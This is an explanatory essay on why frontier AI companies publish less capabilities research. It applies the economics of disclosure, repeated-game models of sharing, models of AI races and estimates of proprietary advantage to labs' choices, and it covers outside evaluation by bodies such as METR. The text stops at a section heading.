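# Why frontier AI companies publish less of their capabilities research, and what makes them accept outside scientific assessment

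## Capabilities research, disclosure and public assessment

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In 2026 the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Meta and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, somewhat behind. These companies once published much of how they built their systems and now publish far less. Whether a private company has reason to publish such work, or to let outside scientists examine it, depends on what it would give away, which varies a lot with the kind of research and the kind of document.

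Lawmakers have needed a sharper definition than "near the highest capability", and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it. According to *California's SB 53*, a guide from the policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the threshold is more than 10^26 computational operations, counting later modifications as well as the first training run. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, and a "large" frontier developer is one with annual gross revenues above $500 million.

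Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more able or cheaper to train. Much of it concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some of this work changes the model and its training procedure, and the rest changes the data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares the two from 2019 to 2024. At the start of that period, the field used a collection of about 9 billion tokens (word fragments) from pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted. By the end, it used scrapes of the whole web, which engineers filter with classifiers that predict what text will improve a model. On what the essay calls a naive reading, better data accounts for most of the period's progress. If that is even partly right, it matters for secrecy, because a company that offers its model for download reveals the architecture but not which web pages it filtered out of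 the training data.

Safety research, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, overlaps with capabilities research. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Further training then makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017 partly as safety work, because people can pick out what they want more easily than they can write it down. When OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in 2022, the new model produced less toxic text and made fewer things up. It was also a much better product. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A company that resolved to publish its safety research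 and keep its capabilities research private would have no principled way to decide whether to publish that result.

This case is not unusual. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of dozens of chat models, found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise and fall with general capability, so a company can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. An earlier paper, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), recommends measuring how a safety method affects general performance and favouring methods that leave it roughly unchanged. This helps to rank projects, but it doesn't cleanly separate safety research from capabilities research, since a method can greatly improve both.

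### Forms of disclosure

Disclosure means making information known outside the company, whether to everyone or to one recipient bound to confidentiality. The forms below run from the widest audience to the narrowest, though an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement may learn far more than any reader of a public document.

A paper published with its code is one of the most open forms of disclosure. Anyone, including rivals, can learn the method, and anyone with enough hardware can run the code to see whether it works.

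In a technical report, the company chooses how much detail to give about a model and its training, and it usually leaves out the code and data. Outsiders with access to the model can test the report's claims about its behaviour, but they mostly have to take the claims about training on trust. A rival can try to rebuild the method from the description, but if the attempt fails, it is hard to tell whether the claim was false or the company left out an essential step.

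A system card accompanies a model and covers its tests, risks and safeguards. Readers learn how the model behaves but not much about how the company built it. They can repeat some of the tests on the public version, but not those the company ran on internal versions. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, often talks to company researchers who study other companies' papers, system cards and risk reports for practical ideas on alignment training and monitoring. But she complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that these documents are rarely detailed enough to be as useful as they could be.

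Another kind of disclosure is the summary figure, a number or a curve published with little supporting detail. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI released the record of how well its base models predict text they have not seen. The measure is the average of −log p over the tokens of a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. This average is the log of the model's "perplexity", and engineers also call it the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that the release gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but judged shared safety measures to be worth that disadvantage.

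Outsiders learned a surprising amount from one curve of OpenAI's pretraining loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to it and found the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, considers the curve the first information from a closed lab to support the claim in that title. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the curve, because the test text comes from the company's own codebase. The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the curve's shape may be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that, but points out that the measure ignores everything after pretraining, and that companies' scores are hard to compare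 because they split text into tokens differently and train on different data.

Confidential reports go to a government or an evaluator rather than to the public. California's SB 53 requires a state office to set up a channel for large frontier developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. The law exempts those summaries from the state's public records law, so the public can't obtain them through a records request.

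When a company shares information with an outside evaluator, the public usually gets a conclusion as well. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 Risk Report, along with other internal data, for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it called a figure above two plausible. Both statements can be true, but a reader of the public version would get a different impression, and only METR was in a position to notice.

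Last, a company can disclose nothing about a model. Outsiders can still probe the model and draw inferences if it is on sale, but they may not know it exists if the company uses it only internally.

### Forms of assessment

Everything described above starts with the company deciding what to release. In public scientific assessment, outside experts examine a company's research or systems and publish their conclusions. The forms of assessment differ mainly in what the experts get to see.

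The compilers of an index score companies against a checklist, mostly from public documents. They can do this without any company's consent. But an index of transparency measures how much a company discloses, and a company could score well by publishing a great deal of unimpressive or even mistaken material. (On the best-known one, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, average scores fell between 2024 and 2025.)

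Outside evaluation gives experts deeper access, because they test the systems themselves. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw reasoning those models write out before answering. Evaluators also test individual models before release, as METR did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

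An audit is narrower, because it checks only whether a company's practice matches a standard or a claim the company has made. Cotra worries that much of the current talk of auditing AI companies is premature. An audit needs a claim precise enough to be false. Cotra argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI systems are too high-level for that and that there are no settled methods of measurement, so outsiders would do more good by producing evidence than by verifying statements. This seems right for broad claims about safety but is less persuasive for narrow ones, such as how many operations a training run used, which an auditor with the right records could confirm or refute.

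In journal peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to independent specialists, who can demand more detail or further experiments before it is published. These reviewers work from what the authors submit and almost never repeat a training run that cost millions of dollars. An expert panel, such as the one behind the International AI Safety Report, surveys the evidence on a whole subject for governments and the public. Its members work largely from published material, so they can do little about what the companies leave unpublished.

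### A method that halves the computation

If a lab finds a training method that reaches a given result with half the computation, a model that used to take 2 × 10^26 operations now takes 10^26. The lab can train that model and save the remaining computation, or it can use all 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that rivals without the method would need twice as much computation to match.

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors during training into adjustments of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. For nearly a decade the default was AdamW. A newer optimizer, Muon, collects the adjustments for a whole matrix of weights and evens them out so that a few directions don't dominate the step. In the experiments of *Muon* (2025), it reached any given loss, a measure of the model's error, with 48 to 52% of the computation that AdamW needed. *Can Muon Fine-tune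 Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) credits the roughly twofold figure to a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI. Moonshot published the study with its code and with snapshots of the model from different points in training.

Rivals adopted Muon after the most open form of disclosure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the Chinese developers Zhipu AI, for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek, for DeepSeek-V4. But the code did not give rivals the whole advantage, because those with a different set-up from Moonshot's had more work to do. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success to a lucky fit between Muon and the rest of its set-up: the software of the time happened to divide up memory in a way that suited Muon, and Moonshot's architecture kept most matrices small.

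The public got a claim that people could test, and the tests have complicated it. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares small models trained with both optimizers from identical starting points. Measured by elapsed time, Muon did better on image models, but AdamW did better on language models because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of the training time. The experiment didn't cover large-scale training, so it doesn't refute Moonshot's claim, but it shows that halving the computation doesn't necessarily halve the training time. Outsiders could hardly have tested this from an announcement alone.

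Had the lab chosen another form of disclosure, roughly this would have come out:

| Form | What rivals learn | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Paper with code | The method and how to run it | The method, and whether it holds up when others try it |
| Technical report | That a twofold gain exists, and perhaps where to look for it | The claimed gain, on trust until someone reproduces it |
| System card | That the lab has a strong model | How the model behaves; usually nothing about the method |
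| Summary figures | That the lab has improved, and how fast | The same |
| Confidential report | Nothing, if the recipient keeps the secret | At most the recipient's conclusion |
| Nothing | What they can infer from the model, its price and former staff | What they can infer from the model and its price |

The row for summary figures omits one problem, which is that a performance curve doesn't show whether a lab found a better method or used more computation. Let C be the computation a lab uses and e its compute efficiency, meaning how much performance it gets from each unit. To a first approximation, the loss depends on the product e × C, so doubling either one puts the lab at the same point on the curve. Rivals would very much like to know which one changed, and regulators probably would too. A model that once took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train is a frontier model under SB 53. If a new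 method doubles the lab's efficiency, the lab can train an equally capable model with 0.75 × 10^26 operations, which is below the threshold. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers perplexity to raw computation as a yardstick for a similar reason, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

A lab would be most likely to reveal e itself through the confidential route, but a recent case suggests that little of what it revealed would reach the public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep rivals from using its confidential information to speed up their own work. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic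 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the withheld items included estimates of algorithmic progress, which would reflect a method that halves computation.

A lab can keep methods such as its optimizer secret and still maintain a reputation for good models, because it can sell the model, let outsiders test it and invite evaluators in. It may even be able to prove that the model being tested is the one its customers use. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), by Anthropic and academic partners, describes a prototype called FlashProve. The provider first commits to a particular model, then supplies a cryptographic proof that this model produced a given response. The proof does not expose the model's weights (Radar Digital, *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models*, 2026). Its overhead of 70 to 95 times (Pogorelec, *Anthropic open-sources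 FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026) is far too high for everyday use. The proof also establishes only which model answered, so evidence of the model's quality has to come from the tests.

A lab can prove that its model is good without revealing how it made the model. Customers mostly want that proof, and the lab can provide it in full while its rivals keep paying twice as much for the same result.

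## The economic theory of when a firm discloses its research

A lab may spend years on failed experiments before it learns to train a model with half the computation, but a rival who reads a good description of the method can use it at almost no cost. Appropriability is economists' term for how much of an invention's value the inventor keeps. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why inventors lose some of that value. Any productive use of information reveals at least part of it, and employees take it with them when they change firms. Patents give only partial protection, because it is hard to say where one idea stops and a similar one begins. Selling the information is also difficult, because buyers don't know what a method is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have no need to pay.

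The point about staff movement applies well to AI labs, because California courts refuse to enforce most non-compete agreements and a researcher can leave one San Francisco lab for another. The point about use applies less well. A car maker can take apart a rival's engine, but a customer who questions a model sees only its answers, which don't show which optimizer trained it or which web pages the engineers excluded from its training data. A rival can train its own model on those answers, but this copies only some of the ability and doesn't reveal the method. Training methods are therefore easier to keep secret than most product designs, as long as the people who know them don't leave.

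A firm that keeps a discovery secret prevents others from benefiting from it. Suppose five labs each spend $1 billion on a training run, and one finds a way to halve that cost. If it keeps the method secret, it saves $500 million and gains a lead over the others. If all five used the method, they would save $2.5 billion in total. Arrow's dilemma is that a discovery, once made, is most useful when everyone has it, but a firm that expects to give its discoveries away has little reason to look for them. Arrow concluded that private firms would spend too little on research. He also expected research to become concentrated in large corporations, which can run many projects at once and cover the losses on failures with the profits from successes.

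Basic research suffers most, because its results mainly feed other research. Arrow thought it would usually be worth a firm's money only if the firm could keep others from using the results. Richard Nelson had argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that universities and public laboratories were better places for such work, since they were much more likely to publish. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson thought he had been too quick to assume that basic researchers ignore practical uses. His own study of the transistor had shown otherwise, and he counted computer science among the fields where people seek deep understanding to solve practical problems. Capabilities research is very similar, since a paper on optimizers is science by any ordinary standard and can also cut a rival's costs within weeks.

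AI companies' heavy spending on research suggests that they expect to keep a good part of its value, whether by secrecy or by being first. This spending could still fit Arrow's prediction that firms spend less on research than would be best for society, because the best amount could be even higher.

### Why buyers read silence as bad news

Appropriability alone would lead a firm to say nothing, but a firm with a good product also wants buyers to know that it is good. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller whose boxes hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller can label a box or leave it blank, but can't lie. A buyer who sees a blank box can conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly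 six, so the seller may as well write the true number.

Economists call this unravelling, because the best firms leave the silent group first. Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers start by valuing every silent firm at the average, 0.5. Every firm above 0.5 then gains by disclosing. The remaining firms average 0.25, so those above 0.25 disclose too, and this continues until only the worst firm is left, with nothing to gain by disclosing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found the same outcome for a salesman who can withhold data about his product but can't misreport it. The buyer's best policy is what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to reveal everything.

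If this result held for AI labs, a law against lying would be enough, and nobody would need to force them to disclose. But it holds only if disclosure costs the seller nothing, buyers can check what the seller tells them, and buyers can tell when the seller is withholding something.

Only some of the claims AI labs make meet the condition that they can be checked. Grossman's example of a checkable claim is the weight of a diamond, and his example of an uncheckable one is a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". Once a model is on sale, its score on a public coding test is like the diamond's weight, because anyone can rerun the test. OpenAI's curve of pretraining loss is more like the doctor's boast, because the company measured it on code that nobody else has. Grossman also showed that a seller can offer a warranty when buyers can't check quality directly. For example,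 buyers may not be able to check how well a car was built, but they will notice if it breaks down, so the seller can guarantee it against breakdowns. AI companies rarely offer guarantees, but they let customers pay by the word and leave when the model disappoints, which partly serves the same purpose.

If a company runs twelve tests and publishes eight, readers who don't know about the other four can't count the omission against the company. A missing test stands out only when every other company reports it.

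### When disclosure has a price

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops short if disclosure is costly. The cost might be an auditor's fee, but the important one for a lab is the proprietary cost, which is what it loses when rivals learn from its disclosures. Zhu's *Verrecchia (1983)* lays out the original model, in which investors also dislike uncertainty and so mark a silent firm down a little further. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives a simpler version without that feature.

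Let disclosure cost c. A firm of quality x that discloses ends up with x − c, and a silent firm gets the average quality of all the silent firms. There is some threshold t above which firms disclose, and a firm exactly at the threshold must be indifferent. If quality varies evenly from 0 to 1, the firms below t have an average quality of t/2, so

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

| Cost of disclosure | Threshold | Firms that stay silent | Value of a silent firm |
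|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Only the very worst | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | All | 0.5 |

When disclosure costs 0.1, a firm of quality 0.15 would keep only 0.05 by disclosing, so it stays silent and gets 0.1. Even a modest cost has a large effect, because each extra 0.1 keeps another fifth of the firms silent. A higher cost also makes silence much harder to interpret. When the cost is 0.3, a buyer can't tell whether a silent firm has a quality of 0.05 or 0.55.

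Smith points out that firms would be better off, on average, if they could all commit never to disclose. Investors' valuations average 0.5 under any policy, so disclosure shifts value between firms, and those that disclose bear the cost. When the cost is 0.1, 80% of firms disclose, and the average firm is 0.08 worse off. But if the cost is proprietary, some of what the firm loses goes to rivals and their customers, and society as a whole may gain. AI companies could therefore benefit from a shared habit of disclosing little, even if it made everyone else worse off.

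A flat disclosure cost is hard to believe for AI labs, since rivals gain more from learning a better method. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) instead assumes that firms whose private information matters more to investors also face higher disclosure costs.

Suppose instead that the cost is a fixed share k of the firm's quality. The best firm in a silent group, with quality t, keeps (1 − k)t if it discloses and gets t/2 if it doesn't. If k is below one half, it discloses, then so does the next best firm, and the whole group unravels. If k is above one half, universal silence is stable, but so is universal disclosure, provided that buyers assume the worst about any firm that goes quiet. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows more generally that full disclosure can survive as long as no firm would rather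 be taken for the worst than bear the cost of disclosing. If AI labs are in this position, a change of expectations could move the whole industry from openness to secrecy without any jump in the cost of publishing.

Disclosing good news may not help rivals. Smith distinguishes news that discourages competitors, such as a firm's low production costs, from news that encourages them, such as strong demand for a product they all sell. A firm has good reason to announce discouraging news. Smith puts technological progress in this group, which seems only partly right for AI. A weak rival may give up when it sees how far ahead a lab is, but a strong one learns that the result is possible and perhaps which approach to try. A performance figure alone would mostly discourage weak rivals, while a paper with code would mostly help strong ones.

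### When a firm may have nothing to disclose

Unravelling also stops short when outsiders can't tell whether a firm has anything to reveal. This is the idea behind Dye's 1985 paper, *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes such silence as "indistinguishable from ignorance". Buyers have to value a silent firm as a blend of an average firm that doesn't know its own quality and a bad firm that is hiding what it knows.

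Let p be the chance that a firm has no information. With quality spread evenly from 0 to 1 and no cost of disclosure, Smith's general condition for the threshold works out to

t = √p / (1 + √p).

If there is a 25% chance that a firm has nothing to disclose, the worst third of informed firms can stay silent because outsiders can't tell them from uninformed ones. Even if the chance is only 1%, the worst 9% can do so. The share that can hide this way never reaches half, so an informed firm of above-average quality always discloses. A high enough proprietary cost, by contrast, can keep even the best firms silent.

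Each model fits a different kind of silence at an AI lab. Dye's argument explains how a company could withhold an unflattering safety result without arousing much suspicion, because outsiders seldom know which tests it has run on its internal models or whether it has a stronger model. The argument can't explain silence about training methods, because everyone knows that a company with a frontier model has some. Smith makes a similar distinction among ordinary firms: when managers plainly have the information, cost is the more likely reason for withholding it. A rule could therefore expose bad safety results without requiring companies to publish them. If companies had to say which tests they had run, p would fall, and they could hide fewer bad results by staying silent.

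### Quality and method

All these models are about disclosing quality, which is what buyers pay for. A capabilities paper reveals method instead, so firms are under little pressure to publish one.

A lab of quality 0.9 discloses when disclosure costs 0.3, because it keeps 0.6 that way and would get only 0.3 by staying silent. If customers can establish the 0.9 for themselves by using the model, publishing the method still costs 0.3 but no longer raises the lab's value. Any positive cost is then enough to silence every firm, whereas in the original example it took a cost of 0.5.

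Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) is about managers who hold both proprietary and nonproprietary information and disclose selectively. Dye defines information as proprietary if revealing it lowers the present value of the firm's cash flows. Anthropic made a similar distinction in October 2026, when it let METR publish broad conclusions about risk but not estimates of algorithmic progress.

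Unravelling would still put pressure on a lab to publish its methods if some audience cared about the method for its own sake. Investors might, since a lab can lose a lead based on a secret when one employee leaves, but they can sign a confidentiality agreement and ask in private. The public is in a worse position because it has to judge a model mostly by using it. People can learn how well a model writes code this way, but they could use it for months without discovering that it behaves badly in rare circumstances. The usual assurance that the market will reveal a product's quality therefore applies much better to capability than to safety.

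### Why firms publish anyway

Economists have looked outside the product market for reasons that firms publish research, and one is recruitment. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared the job offers each biologist received, so that differences in talent could not distort the result. Offers that came with freedom to publish tended to pay less, which suggests that scientists accept lower salaries in exchange for the chance to build a reputation.

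This works only if the scientists have somewhere else to publish. Once all the leading labs restrict papers, researchers who want to publish frontier work must turn to universities, few of which can afford the computation. Researchers' motive to publish also weakens when they hold shares in the company, since a leaked method then costs them money. Having their name on a famous model may also impress the next employer as much as a paper would.

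A second reason to publish is access to other people's science. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued around 1990 that a firm has to do its own research to understand and use what others discover. That explains why a firm does research but not why it publishes any. Nathan Rosenberg's *Why Do Firms Do Basic Research (with Their Own Money)?* (1990) comes closer, treating such research as a way into a network of scientists, who talk more freely to people with something to offer in return. This applies only to what scientists haven't published, since anyone can read a published paper without contributing. The benefit shrinks as a lab pulls ahead and has less to learn from others, or if the best work is being done inside rivals that don't share it.

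The third reason is reputation. Diana Hicks argued in a 1995 paper, reprinted in *The Economics of Science and Innovation*, that a firm's papers attract partners by advertising what its staff know but can't easily write down. Little-known labs need this most. Moonshot AI probably gained more from releasing its work on Muon than OpenAI would have, because OpenAI's products already show how capable its researchers are.

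Finally, a firm can publish to weaken a rival's paid product. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so from 2023 it could give away its Llama models without losing sales, while OpenAI had to compete with a free product. A company has this motive only as long as it doesn't sell the same thing itself, and only if the free version is good enough to attract the rival's customers. This motive is also a better reason to release a model than to explain how to train one.

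These benefits can be real and still be too small to justify publishing. Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, brought the company great prestige but gave its rivals something far more valuable. The studies of recruitment and reputation covered scientists in industries such as biology and electronics, where a firm could often patent a discovery before publishing it. An AI lab that publishes a data recipe usually has no such protection.

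### Sharing between rivals

Labs might also publish because they expect others to do the same. Economists would treat this as a repeated game. In each round, two labs decide whether to share their latest method. A lab that shares loses d and the other lab gains b, which is larger than d, so both do better if both share than if neither does. But in a single round, each lab is better off by d if it doesn't share, whatever the other one does, so neither shares.

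Repetition can rescue the exchange. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a gain in the next round is worth today, and suppose each lab will stop sharing for good if the other ever withholds. Two labs that keep sharing each earn b − d in every round, worth (b − d)/(1 − δ) in total. A lab that withholds earns b once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is therefore worthwhile if

(b − d)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, or δ ≥ d/b.

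If sharing lowers a lab's payoff by 2 and raises the other lab's by 5, the labs need a discount factor of only 0.4, which any company that cares about next year easily meets.

It gets much harder when withholding is difficult to see. Let q be the chance that a lab notices in any round that its partner has held something back. The condition becomes

δ ≥ d / (d + q(b − d)).

With the same costs and benefits and a 10% chance of detection, the labs need a discount factor of 0.87. As the chance of detection, q, approaches zero, no amount of patience is enough. In AI, q is probably low because nobody outside a lab knows what it has discovered. A rival that publishes nothing for six months may be hiding a breakthrough, or it may have found nothing worth publishing. If labs punish every silence, they will end the exchange the first time an honest partner has nothing to share, but if they forgive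 every silence, labs would gain by cheating.

Punishment is also hard to target when labs share research through papers. A lab can stop talking to one rival, but it can't keep that rival from reading a published paper. It can only stop publishing, which also hurts the labs that were still sharing. As the number of labs grows, it becomes more likely that at least one will free-ride and provoke the others into no longer sharing.

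A market in which the winner takes most of the profit makes sharing even harder to sustain, because a lab that shares loses mainly by helping its rival catch up. If the lab loses 90 cents for every dollar its rival gains, d/b is 0.9, and the ratio approaches 1 when the winner takes everything. The discount factor also falls, because a lab that expects the contest to end soon has few future rounds to protect. In AI, sharing could survive if the labs expect to go on selling similar products for decades, but they have little reason to help one another now if they expect that the first company to automate its own research will leave the rest behind.

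The condition applies to each lab separately and depends on what that lab receives. A leader may share valuable methods and get little useful in return. If sharing a method loses the leader 2 and the laggard's methods are worth only 1 to it, d/b is 2, and the leader won't share however patient it is.

A leader might also share research in return for a rival's restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse pacts between competing states in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when the prize for coming first is large, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is moderate. If the competitors were companies, agreeing not to pursue a technology could also break competition law.

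### Knowing where a rival stands

So far disclosure has looked good for society and bad for the firm, but in some models of dangerous technology races, everyone is safer when nobody knows how well the others are doing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. The teams' enmity, e, varies from race to race. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

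Armstrong and his co-authors solve the model for three cases: teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. With two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everybody's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1, µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, with less depending on skill (e = 0.5, µ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

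When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader sets its safety level at the gap between the top two teams divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes almost no precautions in a close race. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Private knowledge is therefore safer when skill varies a lot. When enmity is low and skill matters less, shared knowledge can be safer, as in the second row.

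In this model the most capable team always wins if precautions are equal. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. A competitor whose performance is ahead by k wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the contest. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 65% chance if m is 6. When small leads matter little, neither side gains much by cutting corners, and public knowledge does more good than harm because a laggard that can see it is far behind stops taking risks to catch up. In their main example, secrecy becomes safer than public information once m exceeds about 6.

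They illustrate both effects from the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building up its own arsenal. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and knew that the Soviet Union had 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented that race. Disclosure had the opposite effect with Sputnik, a public demonstration by a rival that was only slightly ahead. The Americans had not been hurrying, but they launched a satellite of their own within four months.

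Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of nuclear physics deals more directly with publication. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists went on publishing important results. Once governments could forecast when a bomb would be ready, the work moved into secret programmes. Better forecasting may also explain why AI labs publish less, since they became more secretive at roughly the time they learned to predict how much more computation would improve their models. But the labs also began to earn large revenues in those years, and a theory of proprietary costs would also predict that they would publish less.

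Both models leave out the decision that matters most for AI companies, whether to disclose, because the modeller sets in advance what each side knows. Emery-Xu and colleagues also write about states competing for a military technology. AI labs fit neither the private nor the public case, because anyone can test a rival's released models but the internal ones stay hidden. Each lab therefore knows roughly where the others were some months ago. Several labs also release powerful models, so safety at the trailing labs matters as well as at the leading one. In an extension where the loser's precautions count too, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that everyone takes less care, because each side bears less of the harm from its own carelessness.

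*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies, rather than states, choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. This supports openness, contrary to the high-enmity result of Armstrong and colleagues. The results differ partly because teams in the earlier model use knowledge of capabilities to decide how many corners to cut in a single contest, while companies that hope to go slowly together over many rounds need it to see whether the other is keeping to the same pace.

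In all these models, the information is about how capable a competitor is. Publishing a method can change how capable competitors are. In the public case of *Racing to the Precipice* with an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8. If it publishes a method that cuts its lead to 0.3, its safety level falls to 0.3. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, has a similar implication. When competitors are only moderately hostile, a laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, and a published method could help it catch up. Publishing a safety method could have the opposite effect if it made precautions easier for everyone to take.

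A lab that wanted to slow a race would therefore do best to show rivals its progress without revealing its methods. An outside evaluator could in principle do this for the lab by examining its internal models in confidence and publishing only an estimate of their capability.

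## Estimates of what a lab's technical secrets are worth

In Verrecchia's model, a firm withholds information when disclosing it would cost too much, but theory alone isn't enough to estimate that cost. For an AI lab, it depends heavily on how much computation its private methods save. A rival gains very little from reading about methods that save 5%, but with methods that save 95% it can train an equally good model at a twentieth of the computing cost.

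Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated such savings from 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they had a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They also had a figure for training computation, which they got by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. They fitted the equation

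ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ c + δ + ν + ε.

Here y is the model's score, adjusted for lucky guesses, and c is its training computation. The left side is the log-odds of the score, a scale on which going from 90% to 95% is a bigger gain than going from 50% to 55%. The term β log₁₀ c is the part of the score that computation explains. The period effect, δ, is the same for all models released in a given period, of which there are three, so it captures methods that spread across the field. The company effect, ν, is the same for all models from one developer, and is the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder, ε, is specific to the individual model.

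The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the computation adds 0.79 to the log-odds. A developer with a company effect (ν) of 0.79 does as well as the study's baseline group of small developers would do with ten times the computation. In general, a company effect of ν is equivalent to multiplying computation by 10^(ν/β).

| Source of the difference | Share of variation in scores | Size in terms of computation |
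|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 32% across all models, 45% among major developers | 1,321 times between the 5th and 95th percentiles |
| Progress shared by the field | 3 to 10%, depending on the sample | 7.5 times from the first period to the last |
| Developer | 14% across all models, up to 34% in some subsamples | Up to 61 times the efficiency of small developers |
| Individual model | 32 to 47%, depending on the sample | 41 times between the 10th and 90th percentiles, for major developers |

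By the study's estimate, computation accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. This figure is computation's share of the total estimated contributions to a single top model's score. The share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. By the study's figures, GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much computation as Llama 2 70B and scored 2.5 higher in log-odds. The extra computation would have added 2.9, shared progress 0.7, and the difference between the two companies 0.3. These contributions total 3.9, more than the actual difference, because GPT-4.5 was an inefficient model by OpenAI's standards.

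Methods mattered much more for small models. Among major developers, the computation needed to score 15% on the test fell by a factor of 50, and company methods and shared progress contributed about equally to the reduction. When the analysis was repeated on a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, shared progress had the same effect as using 11 times the computation, and computation still explained about three quarters of performance at the frontier.

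On these numbers, a frontier lab would lose less by publishing than its secrecy suggests. Suppose a lab has ten times as many chips as a rival and a secret method that makes it ten times as efficient. If the lab publishes the method, the rival's disadvantage shrinks from a hundredfold to tenfold, which is still far too large for the rival to match the lab's best model. A company that mainly sells small, cheap models would lose more, because efficient training may be its main advantage. Frontier labs sell small models too, so they can't ignore this kind of loss.

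### Which secrets the study could detect

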